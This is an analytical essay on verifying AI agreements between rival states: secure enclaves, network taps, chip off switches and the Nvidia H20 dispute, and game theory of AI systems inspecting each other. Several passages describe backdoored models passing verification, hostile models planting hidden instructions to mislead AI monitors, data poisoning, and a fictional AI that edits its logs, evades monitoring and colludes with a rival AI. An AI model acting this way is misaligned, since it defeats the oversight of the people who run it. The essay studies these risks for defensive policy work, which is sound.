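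One example is a company that says it has designed a molecule that passes every safety test, but wants to keep the structure secret. A dishonest company could pick any structure, make up perfect test results and then follow the proof procedure exactly as an honest company would, so the buyer would receive the same messages in both cases. To catch the lie, the buyer would have to order one of the tests itself, which requires knowing the structure. So no procedure can protect the buyer from deception without revealing the secret.

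The same could happen between A and B. Suppose they agree that B's model is too dangerous if an expert thinks its plans for a cyberattack would work. B wants to prove that the expert thought none of them would, without showing A the plans. Chiesa and colleagues show that B can do this if the expert digitally signs each judgement. B can then prove that it holds signed judgements on all the plans without revealing any of them. But the expert sees the plans, and both sides have to trust the expert to sign only honest judgements. The expert is therefore the kind of impartial third party that UNSCOM was supposed to be, though with a narrower task.

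The limit doesn't affect checks that the two sides can write down completely as a program. For example, B could still prove that a stated model got a certain score on an agreed test.

### What secure enclaves add

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only an approved program and hides the program's data from everyone, including the chip's owner. A and B first read the program and approve it. Each then supplies data encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave runs the program, then signs and releases the result. The signature proves that the approved program produced the result.

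This protects A's secrets as well as B's. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. Keeping A's questions secret also prevents B from training its model on them.

Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, and some of Nvidia's AI chips already have them. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used such technology to run jointly inspected code on each other's private data. But these organisations were cooperating, and none had a reason to break into the chip.

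A hostile state would try to extract an enclave's secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that attackers can work them out from the chip's power use and timing, and that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Companies can fix some flaws with new software, but not those built into the hardware, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

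Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers never meant them to resist a great power. If A broke an enclave that B relied on, A could reach whatever was inside. B would also have to trust the company that made the chip, which may be in A's country.

For state secrets, Harack and colleagues would use enclaves or taps only to produce the commitments. The checking would happen in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Cankaya prefers to do the checking in B's own building so that B's data never leaves, but every site could then need its own facility, each with its own risk of leaks.

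### What a correct re-run does and doesn't establish

These systems are best at showing which model B used. The clusters re-run the request with the stated weights, and if B substituted a different model, the answers will soon stop matching. Unlike querying B's public service, this check covers the work B actually did.

The clusters can also show how B trained a model. B could commit to its training data, its code and several intermediate versions of the weights, and the clusters could re-run random stretches of the training. Baker and colleagues caution that a dishonest developer might construct data or intermediate versions that pass this test without the training having taken place, so the clusters would need further tests to catch forgeries.

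The clusters could also test or fine-tune a copy of the model to find out what it can do, but the results would depend on the quality of the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the science of such tests immature and warns that many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems.

Hidden objectives are the clearest example of what these inspections can miss. If B's model has a backdoor, a re-run will reproduce exactly what the backdoor did. The outputs from all three clusters will match, and a zero-knowledge proof would also verify. These methods show only that a stated program produced a stated result, not whether the program's goals are benign. Re-running the training doesn't settle the question either, since a model can pick up an unwanted goal from data that B has declared honestly.

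The records could still help if the model acted on its hidden objective. B has to keep its traffic, so A can ask the clusters to check old records again with better software. B, or the model, would then have to hide its actions from future detection methods. But the programs that judge the traffic may be AI models too, and a hostile model could try to mislead them with instructions hidden in its answers. Cankaya lists this problem and the detection of backdoors among the open research questions.

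### What engineers have built so far

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya reports that many of its parts exist, but most of them were made for other purposes or have worked only on a small scale:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices that monitor Deutsche Börse's exchange network in Frankfurt | A version in which rivals' processors check each other |
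| Active wardens | One built from a programmable switch at Rice University | A hard-wired version that is harder to sabotage |
| Exact re-runs | An emulator that works for a small model | Speed, and tests on the largest models |
| Isolated facility | Devices that examine nuclear warheads and release only a pass or fail | Any such facility for AI |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model | Exact rounding, and proofs for much larger models |
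| Protection against hidden signals | A proposed design | A working prototype |

The estimates for the unbuilt parts are rough. MIRI expects that protection against hidden signals would cost less than 1% as much as the computers it surrounds, but this figure comes from three weeks of research, not a test. Cankaya also leaves open basic practical questions, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

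Forecasts vary on when such systems could be ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China, puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date but expect that B could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

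Much of that progress will have to come from people trying to break the systems. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the AI verification company Lucid Computing, describes plans for a place to do this. Attackers would try to defeat different combinations of taps, enclaves, power readings and re-runs to find out which survive and at what cost.

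## Monitoring devices that could also disable what they monitor

A network tap that only receives light from a fibre can't stop the chips it watches. A monitoring feature built into the chips might be able to. Suppose B's data centre runs on chips that a company in A's country designed, and A wants the chips themselves to help check an agreement. They could do this in three ways:

| Kind of device | What it does | Who decides whether B's chips run | What happens if B disconnects it from the outside world |
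|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sends A a fact, such as where the chip is | B | The chip keeps working, but A notices the silence |
| Refusing | Works only while a condition holds, such as having a valid licence | Whoever sets the condition | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
| Remotely switchable | Stops when someone outside sends a command | Whoever can send the command | The command probably can't arrive |

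A monitoring device that can block a chip from running can amount to a remote off switch. For example, if a chip needs a new licence every 30 days, the issuer can stop it within that time by not renewing the licence.

### How a reporting device could become an off switch

A server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).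 That is accurate enough to tell most countries apart, but not neighbouring buildings.

A chip with a monitor inside it already receives messages from outside and runs a program that responds to them. If that program is part of the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, the chip's maker could turn it into an off switch with an update. The update would only need to add an instruction, such as to stop the chip when a message with the right signature arrives. This wouldn't work if the monitor were a separate box with no connection back to the chip.

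B could refuse all updates, but it would then miss security fixes. Chips usually accept new firmware if it carries the maker's signature. B therefore has to trust the maker, any government that can give the maker orders, and the maker's ability to protect its signing key from theft.

B can't rule out an off switch by examining the chip. Even if B read every line of the firmware and found no switch, next month's version could include one. The switch could also be built into the circuits and triggered by a secret code. If the code were 128 bits long, B would need about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average to find it, which would take 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion guesses a second. Cankaya therefore argues that each side should treat any chip it didn't make itself as untrusted, even after an inspection, and should do the same with foreign software unless someone can prove mathematically that it does only what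 it should.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The United States and China have already had a dispute of this kind over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The American government stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, as Qian (2025) recounts in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

While the ban was in force, Bill Foster, a member of Congress who used to design chips, was planning a law against chip smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes a plan under which chips would report their location after export, and chips without a proper licence would not start. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

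The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced that May, was narrower. It would have required companies to add a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft didn't call for kill switches, and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". The draft left tougher measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. A Chinese buyer might still worry, since due process would presumably be defined by American law and the study could recommend the tougher measures.

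On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States lifted the ban, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and hand over supporting documents. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light. It cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

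Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Even Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

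In its statement, the regulator gave no example of anyone tracking an H20 or switching one off. Its evidence was that Americans wanted chips to have such functions and thought them possible. Nvidia's denial wasn't proof either, since outsiders couldn't check it against the whole chip. It is also unclear what documents could have satisfied the regulator, because even with the complete design, China would still have needed to confirm that the chips matched it and that no later update would add an off switch.

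There is now more evidence that tracking, at least, is practical. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has called location software "technically feasible to develop". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives responded to the requirements in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing.

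On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

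None of this shows that Nvidia's denial in 2025 was false. A company can truthfully say that its chips have no tracking function and later add one through software. But that possibility also gives a foreign buyer reason to worry about a chip that contains nothing suspicious today.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that a kill switch is a weakness that anyone might exploit, whoever it was meant for. Its chips run in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a stolen key could do harm far beyond AI.

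Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in the system, and users distrusted it because it had a government backdoor.

Nvidia also rejected a comparison between a kill switch in a chip and the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone. A phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on, Nvidia argued, whereas a kill switch would be permanent and outside the user's control. It compared the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

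The argument about consent doesn't apply if B accepts a switch in return for the same power over A's chips, but the argument about stolen keys still does. Nvidia's distinction between hardware and optional software has also become less clear, because some customers must now use Fleet Intelligence, which is software.

### American law and Chinese purchases

The Chip Security Act has changed since 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location signals, and would give it a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits would only have to be "periodic", so smugglers could move chips before the auditors arrived. The choice of method also matters to buyers because the text allows mechanisms in firmware, and new firmware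 might make it possible to disable a chip from abroad, which an auditor's visit would not.

In July 2026 lawmakers began trying to add the act and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval that leaders needed to include them in the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), which had not yet become law.

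Soon after the summons, Chinese authorities told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling its more powerful H200 chips in China, although Washington still allowed such sales case by case. Faisal adds that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

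The particular concern about government work would make sense if officials feared a hidden switch. But China also wants to grow its own chip industry, and American rules have limited what Nvidia can offer. The sales figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

### Ways to rule out a hidden switch

B could largely remove the danger that A will switch off its chips by making them itself, provided it also controls the design tools and factories. But A then can't trust anything the chips report about themselves, and B may have to accept slower chips. It works better for B to make the chips that do the computing and A to make separate monitors. B can unplug a monitor to test whether the data centre depends on it. If the data centre stops, A could have used the monitor to stop it. Even if the data centre keeps running, B still has to check that the monitor can't send anything to the chips.

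Another option is to publish the chip's design so that experts everywhere can look for a switch. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop open designs for the parts of a chip that control how it starts and protects its data, and they want chipmakers to adopt those designs. B would then have to scan some chips and compare them with the published design. Baker and colleagues list reliable comparison as an unsolved problem.

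If B could recognise a tampered chip, checking a random sample would work well against an attempt to disable a whole data centre. If A had to tamper with half of B's chips to do this, and B took apart ten at random, B would miss the tampering only about once in a thousand times (1 in 2¹⁰). But A might do almost as much harm by tampering with far fewer chips, because a training run that links thousands of chips may stall when a few fail. If A tampered with 1% of the chips, a sample of ten would miss the tampering about 90% of the time.

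Cankaya would build each network tap from several simple devices with different supply chains and compare their results. This is a good way to catch a device that reports false results, but it may not keep a sabotaged device from stopping B's chips, depending on how B connects the devices. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of sabotaging its device. If B's chips run only when both devices approve, the chance of a stoppage rises to almost 10%. If one approval is enough, the chance falls to 0.25%, but B can then escape the check by corrupting a single supplier.

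### The case for an off switch

Some advocates of verifiable chips would see a known off switch as an advantage. If an agreement only lets A detect violations, A must respond with sanctions, which are slow, or with sabotage or force, which are dangerous. With a switch, A could stop a forbidden training run within minutes without damaging anything, and could turn the chips back on once B complied. Foster's plan for chips that won't start without a licence uses the same idea against smugglers.

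Coe and Vaynman's model gives a sense of how much a switch might add. In the worked example, before A increased its monitoring, one secret attempt to arm was worth about 5.06 to B and honesty was worth 4.95. Suppose that if B succeeds in arming, a switch has a chance s of reducing its payoff from 7 to 4, as if it had never armed. The attempt is then worth

−0.5 + 0.9 × [0.5 × (7 − 3s) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5.5)] ≈ 5.06 − 1.35s.

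B no longer gains by cheating once s reaches about 8%, so even an unreliable switch could save the deal.

This assumes that A can use the switch only against a violation. If A could use it at any time, A would do better in a conflict and demand more to stay in the deal. If this moved 0.5 units of conflict value from B to A, B's reward for honesty would shrink, and the switch would have to work about 21% of the time to deter cheating.

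A switch also works only on the chips that contain it. B could run a forbidden project on domestic or smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. A switch would be most useful if B had few other chips, but B would also be most afraid of A misusing it in that case.

Reporting alone can provide some enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A and B could agree to treat a monitor that stops reporting the same way, though A would still have to decide how to respond.

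### Who may use the switch

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A chip could hold a list of five parties and stop only when enough of them have signed the order.

Suppose the five are A, B and three neutral states. A always votes to stop B's chips and B always votes against. Each neutral state judges correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The right number of votes then depends on which mistake the parties fear more:

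| Votes needed | Chance of stopping B's chips when B is innocent | Chance of stopping them when B has cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Three votes look best here, but A might pressure all three neutral states at once, so their errors wouldn't be independent. The states would also need evidence they could understand and trust. If the chips run B's air defences, B may reasonably consider even a 2.8% chance of a wrongful shutdown too high, so the parties might have to exempt military systems that A most wants to control.

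The voting rule also has to cover firmware updates. If the chip's maker can still issue them alone, it can replace the rule with one that gives A control. B could require its own signature on every update as well as the maker's, but this wouldn't remove a switch hidden in the circuits.

The parties could instead put the agreed switch outside the chips, for example in a simple relay on the data centre's power supply. Both sides could examine a relay much more thoroughly than an AI chip. B could try to wire around the relay, so A would need cameras or guards at the site. B would still need another way to check whether the chips contained a second, undisclosed switch.

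## AI systems that inspect each other

Governments have to judge each other's intentions mostly from behaviour, but AI systems may also be able, in principle, to read each other's programs. Suppose A and B are now AI systems with different goals. Each can sabotage the other, but would leave it alone if it could be sure the other would do the same.

Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means leaving the rival alone and defecting means sabotaging it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

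| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. If they meet once and can't see each other's plans, both defect and get 0, although both would have preferred 2.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program instead of a choice. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

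Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The matching rule is also too fragile for AI systems from different developers, whose code would never match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an added comment would make the two programs defect.

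Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that look for proofs about what the rival will do. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the rival will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but in fact they cooperate. Write C for "both programs cooperate" and □C for "there is a proof of C". The argument is then:

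1. A FairBot that finds a proof that the other will cooperate also cooperates. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove □C → C, which means that if there is a proof of C, then C is true.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a formal system that can prove □C → C can also prove C.
3. A proof of C therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The prediction is self-fulfilling. FairBot still never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even when written in different programming languages.

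FairBot can search for a proof without any limit. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. One is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), essentially FairBot with a limit. Another is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a copy of itself | Main drawback |
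|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | The rival's code is identical | Cooperates | Any difference in the code leads to defection |
| FairBot and DUPOC | It can prove that the rival will cooperate | Cooperates | It defects against friendly programs it can't analyse |
| PrudentBot (Barasz and colleagues) | As FairBot, but it must also prove that the rival defects against a program that always defects | Cooperates | It takes advantage of programs that never retaliate |
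| CUPOD | It can't prove that the rival will defect | Defects | Rivals can exploit its trust |

When Critch and colleagues presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly predicted that two DUPOCs would defect. Two CUPODs do defect if they can search through long enough proofs, even though CUPOD looks more cooperative, because a prediction of defection can also be self-fulfilling.

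Critch and colleagues take this as a warning that two institutions may start to fight once they reveal how they work, if they had cooperated only because they didn't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal. They say such institutions should adopt something like DUPOC's rule before they open up. If the same holds for A and B, letting them inspect each other could lead them to fight.

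Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have now settled this for one proof system. In that system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD, the more trusting program, gets −1.

DUPOC is of little use for judging a neural network because nobody can yet prove much about what a large one will do. A program could instead run its rival. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the rival's program and cooperates only if the rival does. When two such programs interact, each simulated program may simulate the other again, until one cooperates outright and the rest then cooperate too. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 1/0.05 = 20 programs long on average. This method works on programs that are hard to interpret, but each side needs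 a working copy of the other.

### What fails without the assumptions

These results assume that the programs can read but not alter each other, that the program being read is the one that runs, and that reading a program doesn't help anyone attack it. Tennenholtz's shared computer satisfies the first two assumptions. Real rivals would have to agree on such a computer, which is the kind of trusted equipment they find hardest to build.

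Suppose A's program can edit B's while reading it. A could make B's program cooperate unconditionally, then defect and get 3. If the edit fails, B's program defects and A gets 0. Tampering is better for A on average if it works more than two-thirds of the time, since 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is what A would get without tampering. If permanently crippling B were worth 10 to A, a success rate above 20% would be enough. B has the same incentive, so each would be safer refusing to let the other read its code.

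Even when nobody can tamper, each side may be able to change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues proved that reading then achieves nothing, because the only stable outcomes in which both sides pick a definite program are those of the original game, where A and B both defect. Testing has the same weakness if a system can recognise the test, because it can behave well during the test and differently otherwise.

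A partial view may be enough if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight small programs that received imperfect information about their rivals. Each cooperated only if it was confident enough that its rival was one it would cooperate with if it knew the rival's identity. When the programs required 80% confidence, they always ended up defecting if the information removed 47% of their uncertainty about that identity, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. Programs that required 50% confidence needed only 14% of the uncertainty removed with the same kind of information, and programs that required certainty needed all of it removed. The figures depend on the eight programs chosen, so they can't show how much A would have to know about B.

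The assumption that reading is harmless is the least realistic for AI systems, because someone who has a model's weights can search them for weaknesses. B's program deters A only because A gets 0 if both defect. If A learned enough from reading B to get 2.5 instead, A would defect whatever B's program did. A would also keep this knowledge after the encounter, which the one-shot game doesn't account for.

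*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies programs that can release private information only under certain conditions. B could use such a program to keep its secrets from a rival that wouldn't cooperate. Both sides would still need to trust the computer that ran the program.

### When the evidence attacks the inspector

Comments in a program can't make a proof checker accept a false proof. An AI system A that inspects system B by reading code, logs and explanations is easier to mislead, and B may have written all of them. B could hide an instruction in a log telling A to report that nothing is wrong, or supply a file that exploits a flaw in the software A uses to open it.

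Both kinds of attack have worked in settings other than inspections. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, hidden instructions worked at least some of the time on each of the 13 models. A would also take a risk by training itself on B's outputs to understand B better. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers, but another copy of the same model had written the lists.

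In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models saw the code of 239 strategies and had to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was relying mostly on the code's logic.

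In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each round, each copy could read its rival's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to deceive their opponents where it helped, including through how their code looked. Only these copies used feints, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

That is mildly reassuring, but the programs were Python scripts, which are far easier to read than a neural network, and the same model did both the deceiving and the reading. Newer models are better at both, and the experiment can't show which skill has improved more.

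*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario, describes two ways mutual inspection could go wrong. In one episode, the American government orders two AI systems to evaluate each other. One of them is secretly working against its developer. It edits its own logs beforehand and draws attention to the other's most suspicious actions, so the human experts can't reach a clear verdict. In another episode, a Chinese company asks its AI to study a stolen copy of an American one. The Chinese AI is also disloyal, so it gets around the company's monitoring, talks to the copy and forms an alliance with it.

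The story isn't evidence that AI systems would do this. But inspection that lets two AI systems trust each other may also help them collude against the people who ordered it. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation with this danger in mind, and they suggest controlling how much AI systems can find out about each other.

### Exchanging copies

Suppose A and B agree to examine each other as follows:

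1. Each publishes a cryptographic commitment to its own weights.
2. They exchange copies of their weights.
3. Each examines the other's copy on computers with no outside connection.
4. Each announces whether it is satisfied.

The commitments stop B from waiting for A's copy and then adding an attack on A's particular weaknesses to its own copy. B could still include an attack that works on many models.

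A can learn a lot about B's capabilities by fine-tuning the copy and testing it as many times as needed. It can also place the copy in thousands of invented situations, including some where the copy could apparently sabotage A undetected. This is the closest practical equivalent of a program that simulates its rival. But the copy may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. B itself will also have memories and tools that the weights don't include, and it may have changed since the exchange.

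The examination could therefore leave A with serious doubts about B's intentions. Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that B is hostile, and that its tests raise an alarm for 60% of hostile systems and 20% of peaceful ones. If the tests raise no alarm, A's estimate falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

If hostile copies can persuade their examiner to dismiss half of those alarms, the tests catch only 30% of hostile copies, and A's estimate falls to about 47%. A has then given B a copy of itself and learned almost nothing in return.

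Each side also ends up with a copy that it can attack in private. This isn't an equal trade if A has far more computing power to search for weaknesses, or if B takes longer to retrain. They could avoid the problem by using a sealed facility like the one Cankaya designed for checking computing records. A would send in a copy of itself to examine B's copy, only the verdict would come out, and the facility would then erase both copies. A would never hold B's weights, and if B's copy manipulated the examiner, it could at most cause a wrong verdict. Both sides would have to trust the facility, though.

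A also has to know whether the copy matches the model B actually uses. The commitment proves only that B hasn't changed the file since the first step. To check, A could ask for records of B's work and re-run a random sample on the copy, much as Cankaya's system would.

But B might leave all its decisions about A to a second system that never appears in the records. A could examine the copy perfectly and learn nothing about that system, so B could change its behaviour without A noticing. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem predicts that both sides defect in this situation.

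The exchange is hypothetical. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, people at the companies ran the tests, and neither company shared its models' weights.

### Choosing to be easy to check

A and B might make themselves easier to inspect if they had something to gain. DUPOC rewards only cooperation that it can verify, so a system that expects to meet many DUPOCs has a reason to keep its code simple. Critch and colleagues left open when a whole population would become easier to inspect. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, every population reached full cooperation when the eight programs could read each other completely. But those programs were simple to begin with, so the result doesn't show that a complicated system would give up abilities to become readable.

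Inspecting a rival AI may not require the access needed to subvert it. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on using mathematical proofs to make AI safe, suggests having a neural network write an ordinary program for a task, which people would then verify and use instead of the network. The speaker's group is working on verifying Signal, a messaging app.

A and B could use the same approach for the one decision that worries them, whether to sabotage each other. Each would leave that decision to a small program that both could check. This works only if the program controls every means of sabotage. If B's network can still break into A's computers without the program, checking the program doesn't rule out sabotage.

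Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with about 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months. The researchers had to prove what the programs would do rather than run them, because the programs' own searches for proofs would take too long. The mathematics of proof-based cooperation is therefore well established, but nobody has shown that it works between neural networks.

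### Why undecidability doesn't rule out inspection

Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can predict how every possible program will behave. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to write two programs whose behaviour towards each other is undecidable, but their own programs avoid the problem, and versions with a limit on the search always give an answer. Tennenholtz's programs always finish because they contain no loops.

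A can insist that B use a design that A knows how to check, and treat anything it can't verify as unsafe, as DUPOC does. A then doesn't need a procedure that works on every program, but it will reject some harmless systems.

A neural network that reads a limited amount of text and gives a limited answer always finishes running, so A could in principle try every input. The more immediate obstacle is that there are far too many inputs.

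Small programs can also be hard to check. Duclaux and colleagues couldn't determine the outcome of a few pairings because one program would have to prove that another's search had failed. Nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for the program to find.

### Building a successor together

A and B could build a new AI that both can inspect from the start, instead of checking each other. *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, proposes a successor that pursues a weighted average of its makers' goals and takes over everything they own. A and B would have to check it only while building it. According to the message, this seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

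Two AI systems, A and B, could plausibly verify a successor they build together if it is ordinary software, but this is much less plausible if it is a neural network. They could watch every step of the network's training and still not know what goals it had learned. In one fictional scenario, AI systems jointly design a successor to enforce their deal and aren't entirely sure that it has the goals they intended.

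One of the builders could also plant a backdoor in the project. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns of this risk to shared infrastructure. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor, so A would have to check nearly everything B contributed to the training data.

The handover would also be risky, because B might keep its resources after A gives up its own. They could reduce this risk by programming the successor to act for A alone until B transfers its resources. But A would still have to make sure that B hadn't hidden some computers or a spare copy of itself.

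A and B may not even find a successor they both prefer to a fight. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, another message to the list, describes how this can happen. Suppose a resource can serve A's goal or B's but not both, and each would have an even chance of winning it in a costly fight. Both would rather toss a coin. But suppose the successor gives A's goal a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w, and counts success as 1 and failure as 0. It then values the toss at

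½w + ½(1 − w) = ½,

while serving the more heavily weighted goal is worth at least as much. With w = 0.6, the successor would always serve A, so B would do better to fight. With equal weights, the successor would have no reason to prefer the toss to simply choosing a side. A and B could program it to toss the coin anyway, but they would then have to verify that it would still obey the result when the other goal had the greater weight.

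## How mutual probing could spiral

Nobody has seen two rival AI systems exchange weights or build a successor together. States often break into each other's networks, so for now a covert intrusion like A's is the more likely way for one rival to inspect another's AI. According to the fourth premise of the restated argument, B will respond by hiding its AI more carefully, breaking into A's systems to check on A's AI, or both. If A reacts the same way, two rivals who only wanted reassurance could come close to attacking each other.

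### From one probe to a first strike

After finding A's intrusion, B would first shut A out. B's staff would replace stolen passwords, rebuild the machines A had reached and perhaps move the model to an isolated network. They would do this even if they believed A was peaceful, because other intruders could use the same way in. Hugging Face, for example, began rebuilding its machines in July 2026 without knowing who had attacked it. Nearly everything B does to keep out a saboteur also keeps out an inspector, so the premise is almost certainly right about secrecy.

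It is less certain that B would break into A's computers in return. The NSA did break into the computers of Chinese hackers who were targeting American networks, but B could instead protest, offer an agreed inspection or put up with A's spying, as Lindsay would expect. If A has stolen a copy of B's AI, B has one extra reason to break in. B may be able to tell from its logs which files A took, but the results of A's tests on the copy are only on A's computers, so B has to look there to learn which weaknesses A found.

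Suppose B does. The rivalry could then develop as follows:

1. B isolates its model, so A can't see how the next version differs from the copy it stole.
2. B breaks into A's network to read the test results, and copies A's own model while it is there.
3. A finds B's intruders, which seems to confirm its original fear, and isolates its own model too.
4. Each side now knows less about the other's latest AI, but has an old copy to search for weaknesses and perhaps a foothold that the other hasn't found.
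5. Retraining makes the copies less useful, and defenders may find the footholds, so each side has means of attack that it could soon lose.

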